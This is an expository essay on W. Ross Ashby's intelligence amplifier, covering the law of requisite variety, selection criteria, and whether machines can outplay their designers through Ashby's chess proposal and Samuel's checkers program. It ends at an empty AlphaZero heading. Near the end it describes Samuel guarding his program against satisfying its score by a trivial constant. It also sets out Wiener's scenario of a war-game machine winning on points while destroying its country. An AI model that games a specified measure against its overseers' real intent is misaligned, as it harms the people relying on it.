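# Ashby's intelligence amplifier and the limits set by its selection criterion

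## What is Ashby's intelligence amplifier?

An intelligence amplifier is a machine that increases a person's ability to solve problems. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed the idea in 1956. He reasoned that intelligence is largely the ability to select the right thing from many, and that machines can increase a person's power of selection much as an engine increases the power of their muscles, so machines can increase intelligence. Such a machine needs a test that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and later readers of Ashby have taken this to mean that it can only amplify a test somebody gives it.

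Ashby (1903–1972) was a psychiatrist whose field became cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. He studied at Cambridge and at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, and from 1947 he directed research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester. In 1960 he moved to the University of Illinois, where he taught until he retired. For 44 years he kept a private journal of theoretical ideas, which grew to 7,189 pages. His family has put it online in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, which lists intelligence amplification among the things he is best known for, along with the homeostat, a machine he built in 1948 that restores its own balance after a disturbance.

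### The two texts of 1956

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the amplifier barely a page, in the final section of its last chapter, "Amplifying Regulation". The rest of the chapter deals mostly with devices that keep something steady. Ashby admits there that he has developed the last two chapters "somewhat speculatively", and adds that "the prospects are exciting". He hoped the subject would have practical uses. The preface gives the book's purpose as finding the principles for restoring a sick organism "of fearful complexity" to normal function, and just before the section on intelligence he asks whether people could build a regulator with much more than human capacity to deal with the ills of society.

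The other text, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", is a chapter in the collection *Automata Studies* and discusses how to build the amplifier. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a report in the magazine's science pages, explained the idea to general readers by comparing it to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power. The report also quoted a remark that Ashby passes on in the chapter: "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". A long enough string of random letters does contain the solution to any problem whose solution can be written in letters, but it contains far more rubbish. On this view, the difficult part is picking out the solution.

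By 1956 the idea was already some years old. *From Mechanisms of Adaptation to Intelligence Amplifiers* (Asaro, 2008), a historical chapter on Ashby's philosophy, connects it to Ashby's earlier work on adaptation, and his journal is consistent with that account. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Intelligence* page lists the journal entries he indexed under that word. In 1951 he filed a note on the design of the brain under "magnification of" intelligence. In 1952 he wrote the summary "The essence of intelligence is selection", and about ninety pages later he compared intelligence with power.

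### Variety, selection and the criterion

The argument depends on measuring variety, the number of states something can take. A heater dial with eight settings has a variety of eight. It is often easier to use the base-2 logarithm of this number and count in bits. One bit is a choice between two possibilities, so eight settings make three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Selection is any process that reduces the possibilities, and the fall in variety measures it. Suppose a householder wants the room between 18 and 21 degrees, and on a cold evening only two of the eight settings would achieve this. Ruling out the other six lowers the variety from three bits to one, a selection of two bits. Choosing between the remaining two takes one more bit of selection.

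A householder can keep a room between 18 and 21 degrees by turning the heating up in a frost and down in the sun. The householder is then a regulator, a system that responds to disturbances to keep outcomes within an acceptable set. A thermostat that does the same job is also a regulator. The range of 18 to 21 degrees is the criterion, the test of whether an outcome is acceptable.

Ashby uses the word "selection" broadly. For him, a buyer who picks one of three radios, a designer who settles on one of three circuits, and an owner who turns a three-way switch all perform the same selection, so designing a machine is a kind of selecting. He also insists that the amount of selection is a property of the act of choosing, not of the thing chosen. The same heater setting represents three bits of selection on a dial with eight settings and six bits on a dial with 64. The amount of design in a machine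 therefore depends on what else the machine could have been.

### From selection to intelligence

Ashby observes that almost every puzzle in a puzzle book requires the solver to pick one element from a certain set. To say how many apples John has in his sack, the solver must pick one number from all the possible numbers. In other puzzles, the solver must find one pencil line out of all those that could be drawn through a pattern of dots, or one arrangement of letters in a row of spaces. Ashby finds it difficult to think of any problem, playful or serious, that does not have this form, and he concludes that problem solving is "largely, perhaps entirely" a matter of appropriate selection.

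Intelligence tests can also be described as tests of selection. A tester shows a child a common object and asks its name, and the child must select the proper word from all words. Or the tester asks how the child would look for a ball in a field, and the child must select one of the few suitable paths from all possible paths. Ashby writes that it is "not impossible" that what people call intellectual power "may be equivalent to" the power of appropriate selection, but he does not assert that the two are the same. He argues instead that if a talking black box, a device whose insides nobody can inspect, persistently gave correct answers to difficult problems, observers could hardly deny that it showed the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence.

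His argument then requires that a machine can amplify selection. Ashby defines an amplifier as a device that takes in a little of something and gives out a lot of it. The extra output rarely comes from the input itself. It usually comes from an outside source, which he calls supplementation. A crane driver's effort on the control handle, for example, only moves switchgear, and coal or oil supplies the power to lift the load. An engineer who adds up all the energy finds no gain, while the people on the quay find that a movement of the hand now loads a ship, and Ashby thinks both are right. Selection can also come in stages and from several sources, so a person who makes one small selection, such as choosing a suitable machine, can bring about a much larger one. His law of requisite variety, which limits what a regulator can achieve to the variety it has available, rules out simple magnification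 but allows this indirect route.

From these premises, Ashby writes, "it seems to follow that intellectual power, like physical power, can be amplified". He then drops the caution and writes, "Let no one say that it cannot be done", arguing that genes do it every time they form a brain that grows into something better than they could have specified in detail. So he hedges the claim that intelligence is selection but states flatly that selection can grow. A reader could accept that selection can grow and still doubt that it is all there is to intelligence.

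The cybernetician Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Intelligence* credits Ashby with the definition "appropriate selection", then adds a part of intelligence that Ashby mostly left alone. Before people can choose among possibilities, they have to draw the distinctions between those possibilities. Krippendorff regards this as the creative part of intelligence, which appears in innovations and avant-garde art but also in social deviance. Intelligence tests miss it because the tester has already drawn the distinctions and fixed the number of alternatives. In Ashby's defence, listing alternatives is itself a selection from some wider set, but someone still has to specify that set, and the puzzle books don't explain how.

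A further gap is that appropriate selection always requires a criterion, and Ashby's page on amplifying intelligence does not discuss where the criterion comes from. On an intelligence test, a child's answer scores as correct because it agrees with the tester's key. Ashby knew this. One of the aphorisms in his card index is that an intelligence test measures how much the tester and subject think alike.

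### The generator and the selector

Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* attributes the device to Ashby and describes it as typically having two separate systems. One generates descriptions of alternative courses of action, and the other selects the appropriate ones more reliably than chance would. Information circulates between the two until an alternative satisfies the selection criterion.

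Filling a five-letter gap in a crossword illustrates the loop. The generator produces five random letters, and the selector checks whether they form a dictionary word and agree with the letters already in the grid. The loop repeats until a string passes both checks, and that string is the answer. There are 26⁵ = 11,881,376 possible strings, or about 23.5 bits of variety. If exactly one of them passes, the loop has performed a selection of about 23.5 bits. A generator that does not record failed strings would need nearly twelve million attempts on average, but the person who built the loop never had to know the word. Krippendorff likewise writes that the designer may not know the full range of alternatives and does not need to.

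In this crude version, the generator only supplies a large number of candidates. The selector alone separates the answer from noise, so a mistake in its test carries over into the result. If the dictionary contains a misprint that fits the grid, the loop will stop at the misprint just as it would at the correct word.

Ashby describes the selecting part in the chapter before the one on amplification. He pictures two coupled machines, one of which can come to rest in various states while the other "vetoes" some of them. He says an imaginative observer can almost hear the vetoing part say "no good, still no good ..." until a state turns up that it keeps permanently. He sees no other way for a purpose-built selecting machine to work, and he suggests that someone might build one for the programme "hinted at in the final section". That section is about amplifying intelligence, so the veto is part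 of Ashby's own conception of the device.

The homeostat already worked on this plan. One part of it, which Ashby calls B, acts on another part, A, until A becomes stable with its needles at the centre. B rejects or keeps the states that random variation produces. Once A has settled, it acts as a regulator itself, against disturbances that would drive the needles apart. Ashby concedes that the regulator B produces is extremely simple, but he holds that it does not differ in principle from a regulator of any complexity.

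### Where the word "external" comes from

According to Krippendorff, the selector uses "an externally specified criterion". He says the intelligence that the device amplifies comes from the outside choice of a criterion and from the construction of the machine. Read strictly, this means that an amplifier never produces its own criterion. That reading easily leads to the view that the device can only magnify a standard somebody else has set.

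The phrase is Krippendorff's, and the final chapter of the *Introduction* has no equivalent. Ashby comes nearest to it one chapter earlier, where he asks how a regulator comes into existence. Some "responsible entity", which he labels Q, reduces many possible machines to one, acting "in relation to the goal". Here the goal belongs to the maker. But Ashby explains how the first regulators arose by natural selection, which has favoured regulators throughout the earth's long existence. A regulator may therefore have been made by another regulator, or it may have survived selection without anyone outside the process specifying anything.

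His aphorisms also support both views. In one, he writes that a computer knows no ethics, only its set goal, which is close to Krippendorff's clause. In another, he describes the species as fundamentally aimless, finding its goals as it goes along. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby identifies information as the limit on machine intelligence. He writes that people can make machines as intelligent as they please, but that neither a machine nor a human being can select better than chance except as a consequence of information received and processed. The information need not come from the designer. In the *Introduction*, the environment supplies much of what shapes an adult brain.

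Krippendorff's clause fairly describes a machine that somebody builds to solve a problem they already have. Ashby gives no argument in these passages that it applies to all selection, and his account of natural selection counts against that.

### Three senses of "exceed"

Whether a machine can exceed its criterion depends on what "exceed" means. A machine exceeds its criterion in quantity when it performs more selection than the criterion contains. For example, a householder sets a heater's thermostat once to a band of 18 to 21 degrees, and the thermostat then makes thousands of correct adjustments. This is the sense that matters for Ashby's chapter on regulation.

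The machine exceeds a person in skill when it does better by the criterion than the person who supplied that criterion could. For example, a thermostat keeps a room within the chosen temperature range all night, which the householder could not do by getting up to turn a dial. Krippendorff uses this sense when he defines amplification as an increase beyond the intelligence of the controlling system and gives the example of a chess program that outplays its programmer.

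To exceed its designer in standard, a machine would have to follow a better criterion than the one it was given. For example, a controller told to keep a room within a set temperature band might detect that a baby there sleeps badly at 21 degrees and lower the upper limit to 19 without being asked.

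## How can a small amount of selection produce a large amount of regulation?

A thermostat makes thousands of corrections after a single turn of its dial. Ashby explains how this is possible by starting with a limit that applies to every regulator, then showing that, within this limit, a person can still get far more regulation out of a machine than they put into it.

### The law of requisite variety

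Ashby derives the limit from a two-player game. One player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. The table below shows this game for a room that stays at 20 degrees if nothing disturbs it. A draught cools the room by two degrees and sunshine warms it by two. The heating system can cool the room by two degrees, heat it by two or do nothing.

| Disturbance | Cool | Do nothing | Heat |
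|---|---|---|---|
| Draught | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| None | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Sunshine | 20 | 22 | 24 |

With all three responses, the system can bring the room to 20 degrees whatever happens. A system that cannot cool can still heat against the draught and do nothing on a calm day, but sunshine takes the room to 22, so two different temperatures occur. If the system always does the same thing, three different temperatures occur.

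This is a matter of counting. No temperature appears twice in any column, so each response leads to 20 degrees for only one disturbance. A regulator with three responses can therefore bring at most three disturbances to the same outcome, and if it faced nine disturbances, at least three outcomes would remain. In general, the number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

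V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the responses and V(E) the variety of the outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety".

A looser criterion makes regulation easier. If any temperature from 18 to 21 is acceptable, the draught needs no response, and the system needs only two responses, cooling when the sun shines and doing nothing otherwise. Ashby lists lowering the standard as one way to make regulation possible, though he finds it somewhat trivial. An economist or a psychotherapist who can neither lower the standard nor gain capacity has to decide which disturbances to control and which to neglect, unless they discover that the disturbances are less varied than they looked.

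The counting holds only if no outcome appears twice in a column, which is often untrue of real rooms. Thick walls might keep a room at 20 degrees through both a draught and a calm day, without any heating. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the lower limit on V(E) drops by a further log k. This term, which later writers call buffering, covers the variety that the surroundings absorb without the regulator's help. A tortoise's shell works this way by reducing many kinds of blow to the same negligible disturbance, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust.

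People often quote the law of requisite variety without its buffering term. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, concludes that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, Heylighen and Joslyn warn that such a strong version of the law does not hold in general. They give the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

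In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls the law of requisite variety a "limited tautology" that may lead designers to miss other options. Ashby had already accepted part of this criticism, writing that the law owes nothing to experiment and comparing it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. A tautology can still rule things out, as arithmetic does. Dewhurst's practical complaint is stronger, because a designer who forgets about buffering might add responses to a heating system when insulation would be cheaper.

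### The law in terms of entropy

A simple count treats rare and common disturbances alike. Entropy takes account of how likely each one is. It measures average uncertainty in bits, and it equals the logarithm of the number of possibilities when all of them are equally likely. In this form the law is:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

H(D) is the uncertainty about which disturbance will come, H(R) is the uncertainty about which response the regulator will make, and H(E) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome. In terms of entropy, the condition on columns is that, given the response, the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where the bar means "given".

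Ashby's proof is short. The joint uncertainty of D and R is the same whichever of them one counts first, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). By the condition, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint uncertainty of R and E. Two variables together are never more uncertain than the sum of their separate uncertainties, so this in turn is at most H(R) + H(E). Rearranging the terms gives:

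H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The extra term, H(R|D), is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always meets the same disturbance with the same response, and the formula then reduces to the simple one. The regulator's variety helps only to the extent that it depends on the disturbances. A heater that switches on and off at random has plenty of variety, but its responses are unrelated to the weather, so H(R|D) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and the heater provides no regulation.

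*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists requisite variety among four things that anyone needs in order to be in control. In the paper, requisite variety includes a system's power to intervene, how often it can intervene, and whether its decisions use that power.

### What a controller gains by looking

Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller gains by observing the system it controls. Engineers call a controller open-loop if it acts without measuring anything, as a hand brake does, and closed-loop if it measures first. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an online guide to the theorem, uses the handier words "blind" and "sighted". The limit is:

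ΔH(sighted) ≤ ΔH(blind, maximum) + I(X;C)

ΔH is the fall in the entropy of the system X. I(X;C) is the mutual information between X and the controller C, which is the number of bits the controller's state carries about the system.

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cloth, and a controller may either leave it or turn it over. Neither action makes the hidden coin more predictable, so a blind controller removes no entropy. A controller that looks at the coin first can always leave it heads up, using one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* also treats a faulty sensor. If the sensor errs one time in ten, the coin ends up tails one time in ten. The controller then removes about 0.53 bits of entropy, equal to the information the sensor provides.

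One bit of observation can bring more than one extra bit of order, because the blind maximum in the formula covers every possible starting condition, not just the actual one. Suppose a memory holds 1,000 random bits, and a coin toss decides which of two buttons erases it and which does nothing. A blind controller erases the memory half the time and so removes about 500 bits of entropy. A controller that learns the result of the toss erases the memory every time and removes 1,000 bits, so one bit of observation gains about 500. The theorem still holds, because the blind maximum includes the case where the left button always erases the memory, and in that case a blind controller could also remove 1,000 bits.

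*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, an online essay, likewise finds that a single bit of observation can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization, provided the world is already set up to allow it. Ashby's term for this outside help from the eraser is supplementation.

A regulator that works all year needs a steady supply of information. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) prove in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* that information must flow from the system to the controller's actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the control stopped. For example, if a switch flips at random once a second on average, a controller needs at least 0.49 bits a second to keep it in the right position 70 per cent of the time, and at least about 6.5 bits a second to keep it there 99 per cent of the time.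 An older result, the Data Rate Theorem, gives the rate needed to stabilise an unstable system but not the extra rate needed to hold it more precisely.

All these limits concern what passes from a system to its regulator. They do not require the designer to supply the same amount.

### How selections add up

Ashby's rule for designers is that their total selection cannot exceed the sum of the separate selections, measured in bits. Singling out one card from a pack of 52 takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Naming the suit is a selection of two bits and leaves 13 cards. A further selection of three bits divides that number by eight, which leaves 1.6 cards on average. The two selections total five bits, so singling out one card requires about 0.7 bits more.

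The rule fixes the total amount of selection, but several people or things can contribute to it. Ashby imagines a husband who decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest of the choice to his wife. She might in turn narrow the choice to two models and toss a coin. The husband contributes only a price limit but ends up with one particular car out of the whole market. Similarly, a Roman general, after making many decisions himself, would often settle the rest by the flight of the next flock of birds.

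Choosing between the two models by coin toss adds one bit to the total, and so would choosing after an hour of careful comparison. Bits measure how far the possibilities have narrowed, regardless of whether the choice was good.

### Power in two stages

Machines that amplify force have a similar structure. Ashby describes one that runs on compressed air and can serve as a crane. Air enters through a narrow opening and either escapes through a valve or collects in a bellows beneath a heavy weight. When the operator lifts one end of a light rod, the other end closes the valve further, pressure builds in the bellows, and the weight rises. The rising weight lifts the rod's pivot, which opens the valve again, so the load stops at a height that matches the position of the operator's hand. A force of one pound moving through an inch can raise 1,000 pounds by an inch.

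This is consistent with the conservation of energy, because the operator works against a little friction and the pressure at the valve in the first stage, and the expanding air does the lifting in the second. Ashby compares the operator to a boy whose father does all his heavy lifting.

Ashby treats regulation the same way. The law of requisite variety rules out only direct magnification. When one regulator creates another, the second may have more capacity than the first, because the second has its own inputs.

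### The stabiliser, the thermostat and the mechanics

In the first of Ashby's three examples, fluctuations in the mains voltage reach a man's apparatus hundreds of times a second, far too fast for him to correct by hand. A manufacturer's catalogue lists a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. He picks the stabiliser, a selection of one item from three, or 1.6 bits, and the voltage stays steady for a year. If each fluctuation needed only one bit of correction and they came at 100 a second, the stabiliser would perform more than three billion bits of selection in that year.

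Most of the supplementation comes from the manufacturer, whose engineers had narrowed a huge range of possible circuits to one that works. The fluctuating voltage supplies the rest by acting on the stabiliser directly. Ashby expects readers to dismiss the example because the buyer depends so obviously on the manufacturer, and replies that a crane driver depends just as obviously on a power supply. The reply is fair, but the example shows how much the buyer relies on other people's work. If the catalogue listed no stabiliser, no choice from it would help him. Unlike coal, however, a good design is not used up, so it can supplement the choices of any number of buyers.

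The second example depends on repetition. Ashby describes a water bath, a tank that a laboratory keeps at a constant temperature. A draught, sunshine or a cold object may disturb it, in any order. A year with 400 such disturbances could unfold in 3⁴⁰⁰ different ways, which is about 634 bits of variety. Full regulation needs at least as much variety in the year's responses. But each kind of disturbance always needs the same response, so a bath that follows three fixed rules can deal with every possible year. There are only 27 ways to assign three responses to three disturbances, so choosing the right rules takes less than five bits.

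Ashby then gives figures for a bath thermostat. The temperature needs correcting 100 times a day for a year, each time either up or down, which makes 36,500 corrections of one bit each. If making the thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, it performs about 36 times as much selection as went into making it. The extra selection comes from the surroundings, because the water's temperature acts on the thermostat at every moment without the owner having to pass the information on.

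The factor of 36 depends on the figure of 1,000 bits, which Ashby picks as an example, and on how long the thermostat lasts. It breaks even after ten days, and if it lasts two years the gain doubles to 73. Ashby says that a machine need not amplify at all. The total of 36,500 bits also assumes that each correction is equally likely to go up or down, whatever came before. If the bath cooled every evening and warmed every morning, a clock could determine many of the corrections, and they would involve far less selection.

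The criterion takes fewer bits to specify than the machine. If the thermostat's dial has 64 temperature settings, choosing one takes six bits, and that choice sets the target for all 36,500 corrections. If the dial were set five degrees lower, the same thermostat in the same weather would keep the water five degrees cooler all year. The corrections outnumber the bits in the criterion by more than 6,000 to one, but that ratio leaves out the 1,000 bits that went into the machine and all the information the thermostat gets from the water.

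In Ashby's third example, twenty men have to keep two thousand rooms at constant temperature and humidity. If each room needed as many corrections as the water bath, each man would have to make one about every nine seconds, day and night. The men may find the task impossible if they work the controls themselves. If they instead build and maintain air conditioners, they may have enough capacity to keep the machines working, and the machines can keep the rooms steady. The supplementation comes from whatever else went into designing and manufacturing the conditioners, and from the rooms, whose temperature and humidity affect the conditioners directly rather than through the men.

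A doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy might claim to regulate the rooms at a third level. *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979) extended Ashby's theory to this kind of amplifying regulation and used it to explain social hierarchies. According to *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993), the law is that weaker and more uncertain regulators need more levels to get the same result.

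Signals that pass through more levels are also more likely to suffer from noise, corruption and delay, according to Principia Cybernetica's *Control hierarchy*. The mechanics avoid most of this problem because the readings from the rooms stay at the bottom level. The problem would return if a manager insisted on approving every temperature change.

### Genes and brains

Ashby thought that the higher animals used amplification long before engineers did. An animal's genes can hold only a limited amount of variety, and species that use it efficiently are more likely to survive. The genes can specify a regulator directly, so that the animal responds to each disturbance in a genetically fixed way throughout its life. Mammals use an indirect method, in which the genes form some basic regulators in the embryo's brain that bring the animal no immediate advantage. From birth onwards, these regulators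 act on the cerebral cortex and develop in it a much larger regulator than the genes could have specified directly.

The supplementation comes from random sources and from the environment. Ashby gives no figures for the capacity of the genes or of the brain, so this example has no ratio to compare with the thermostat's 36. A thermostat's rules stay the same, and the water only determines which one applies at a given moment, whereas a young mammal's environment also affects which rules the animal will have.

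### More selection and better selection

Machines commonly select more bits than their criterion contains. Setting a thermostat to one of 64 temperatures supplies six bits, and the thermostat exceeds that total on its seventh one-bit correction. It would do so just as quickly if its owner had set the dial to the wrong temperature. The number of bits therefore does not show that the machine chooses better than its owner would, or that it could find a better setting than the one it was given.

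Even with a clear standard for each of the water bath's 36,500 corrections, the owner must still decide how to judge the year as a whole. Ashby points out that someone who buys three lottery tickets and wins on one has done well, while someone who is tried for murder three times and acquitted only once has not, although each has one good result and two bad ones. For the water bath, success over a year might mean never failing badly, or it might mean keeping the average error small.

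## Can a machine judge better than the person who designed it?

Counting bits cannot show whether a machine has better judgment than its designer. Ashby took up that question in March 1952 at the ninth Macy conference, part of a series of meetings on cybernetics for engineers, mathematicians, biologists and social scientists. The discussion, which used chess as its example, fills only four pages of the printed transcript, but he published a longer paper the same year, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?". Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists both.

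### Ashby's chess player

A machine might beat its designer at chess simply by calculating more moves ahead. Ashby set such machines aside because he wanted one that looked no further ahead than its designer. Both would then have to judge positions they could not calculate to the end. A designer might do this by counting the pieces or by asking how well protected the king is. To win by judgment alone, the machine must form better criteria than its designer can provide.

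Ashby proposed starting with criteria that nobody had chosen, because it seems impossible for a machine to judge better than its designer if the designer has to supply the criteria. The machine takes random transformations, which are rules for turning the arrangement of the pieces into some other pattern or quantity, and gives random valuations to the results. It then plays using these transformations and valuations, keeping them if it wins and breaking them up to try others if it loses.

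One random rule might count the pieces on white squares and treat a high count as good. A machine that relied on this rule would usually lose and then discard it. Another rule might happen to measure how many squares the pieces can reach, which does affect who wins. The designer does not need to know which rule is better, and only has to supply the rules of chess, a source of candidate rules and a mechanism that discards whatever the machine was using when it lost.

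The homeostat's veto works the same way, with stable needles in place of a won game. Ashby's other model was evolution. The index of his notebooks, ashby.info's *Chess*, shows that in 1951 he filed chess and evolution on the same page, each as an "information amplifier". A few pages later he wrote that eliminating wrong moves at chess may eliminate too much. The plan he presented in 1952 has a similar weakness. A player can judge most positions well and still lose through one mistake, and the machine would then break up its good valuations along with the bad one.

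### Does chance add anything?

Two engineers at the conference objected. Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener during the war on predicting the paths of aircraft, said that randomness adds no information. Jerome Wiesner, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that a systematic search would do just as well.

Bigelow was right about randomness. A random source produces the same mixture of candidates whatever the rules of chess are, so its output carries no information about which candidates are good. His objection would hold against a machine that only made random choices, but Ashby's machine also keeps or discards its choices according to the results of its games, and it gets the information from those results. If every game ends in a win or a loss, each result supplies at most one bit, so a hundred games supply at most a hundred. They usually supply less, because a machine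 with bad valuations loses nearly every time and another loss adds little information.

Wiesner's point is also sound. A machine that worked through a complete list of valuations in order would eventually reach the good ones, and it would never try the same one twice. Chance is useful because designers who write out a list are likely to include what they already believe about chess, and a random draw is an easy way to get beyond those beliefs. A systematic list with enough strange entries would do the same.

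A game can supply information even when a computer plays against itself and nothing reaches it from outside. The rules determine what follows from every possible move, but a designer who knows them still cannot work out everything they imply. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three billion choices a second. Playing games works out a small part of what the rules imply. This fits Ashby's later statement that selection better than chance depends on information both received and processed.

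### Final and intermediate criteria

Ashby's machine uses two kinds of test. Winning is the final criterion, which determines whether the machine has succeeded. The valuations are intermediate criteria, rules that the machine uses during play and keeps or discards depending on whether it wins. The machine can replace these rules any number of times, but it never replaces winning as the final criterion. The designer's skill at chess does not limit how good the rules can become.

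The machine can exceed its designer in skill while its standard stays the same. A weak chess player and a grandmaster both want checkmate, but the grandmaster is better at recognising, twenty moves earlier, which positions lead to it. A machine can improve at this without anyone telling it how.

Other things do limit the improvement. A machine cannot adopt a valuation that its generator never produces. In 2007 researchers at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no valuation can force a win against a perfect opponent. Time is also a limit, though Ashby noted in 1961 that knowing the goal of a search, and especially the intermediate goals, "can cut the time fabulously".

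### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a machine much like the one Ashby had described, though for checkers (draughts) instead of chess. His program looked at least three moves ahead, and further when captures were pending. It scored each position it reached and assumed its opponent would always choose the move worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of terms. The first term was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Other terms measured features such as mobility and control of the centre.

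In the version that learned by generalising, Samuel supplied a list of 38 further terms but did not say how much each was worth, or even whether it was good or bad. The program used 16 at a time and kept the rest in reserve. After each of its moves, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it obtained by looking ahead from the new one. If the position had turned out better than expected, that was a reason to give more weight to the terms that had favoured it and less to those that had counted against it. A term that repeatedly showed the weakest connection with the difference between the two scores went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it.

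The program used wins to decide which set of weights to keep. One player, Alpha, changed its weights as it played, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three of these the program cut Alpha's most important weight to zero. This drastic change has the same purpose as Ashby's breaking up, because it frees a player stuck with weights that no small change can improve.

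Samuel's checkers program supports Wiesner's objection, because it took new terms from the list in a fixed order rather than at random. In the first version, a rejected term came up again after 176 moves. But one of Samuel's terms shows why it is useful to look beyond what experts already believe. It measured how widely the pieces were spread about one of the board's diagonals, which has little to do with ordinary checkers lore. Samuel says he found such terms more or less by accident.

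The program played extremely poorly in the first seven games of a series of 28. By the third group of seven, some fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching better-than-average play. Alpha won 16 of the 28 games and lost 12. Samuel then made the learning more stable, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. He warns against comparing the two series too closely, because a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights during part of the second.

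The game results alone could not have taught the program all this. There are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 terms from 38, so singling out one set takes about 34 bits, without counting signs or weights. Twenty-eight games that each end in a win or a loss supply at most 28 bits. The program learned much more often than once a game, because about 20 of the 68 moves in a typical game led to a change in the scoring.

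These frequent lessons needed a fixed standard. Samuel saw that a program that only made its earlier scores agree with its later ones could succeed by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes. The scores would always agree, but they would not show who was winning. He prevented this by forcing the program to keep the term for piece advantage and by fixing its sign himself. With the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and would have kept improving at it. Piece advantage is only an intermediate criterion in checkers, where a player wins by leaving the opponent unable to move, but the program could not change that criterion any more than it could change the rule for winning.

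Samuel concluded that, in only eight or ten hours of playing time, a computer can learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. This differs somewhat from the contest Ashby had asked for, because the program could look as many as 20 moves ahead along some lines, and part of its advantage over Samuel may have come from calculation. The games between Alpha and Beta are better evidence about judgment, because both players used the same procedure for looking ahead but valued positions differently.

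Samuel's checkers program did not have to be a champion to outplay him. Its judgment surpassed his but was still well short of the best human judgment. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a later analysis of the game by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. Schaeffer found that the game was level until Nealey made an elementary mistake, and that the program later made a serious mistake that Nealey failed to exploit. Nealey won a rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the two contenders for the world championship each played four games against the program and won all eight.

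### Wiener and Samuel

In December 1959 Wiener used checkers machines to attack the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Checkers machines clearly outplayed their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The list of factors they could consider might be rigid, he wrote, but people who had played against them found originality in their tactics and in the weights that made up their strategy.

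Wiener admitted that the machines were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because they used the same strategy throughout the game, although an almost empty board calls for a different one. Samuel had reported, for example, that after 28 games his generalising program still could not win with two kings against one when the single king sheltered in a particular corner. Wiener thought that a machine could learn a separate policy for the end of the game. He described several levels of judgment, from tactics through strategy to deciding how much of the past is still relevant. He saw no particular level at which machines would have to stop, though in a game each level is still a means of winning.

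Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing that was not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

This is compatible with Samuel's own paper of the year before, though it sounds like a retreat from it. His subsidiary intentions correspond to intermediate criteria, and he was right that his program got its purpose from him. But Wiener was right that the program did not get its skill from Samuel, who had not known the correct weights and so could not have put them in. The phrase "put in" blurs this difference, because a programmer can put in a way of finding good weights without putting in the weights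 themselves.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed more deeply about danger. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) declares that AI is no threat to man, and *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), written after Wiener's death, called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". But the argument about the genie does not answer those fears. In the stories Wiener retold, magic is dangerous because it fulfills requests literally, and it needs no will of its own to do harm. He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country while faithfully pursuing the goal its programmer specified.

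### AlphaZero

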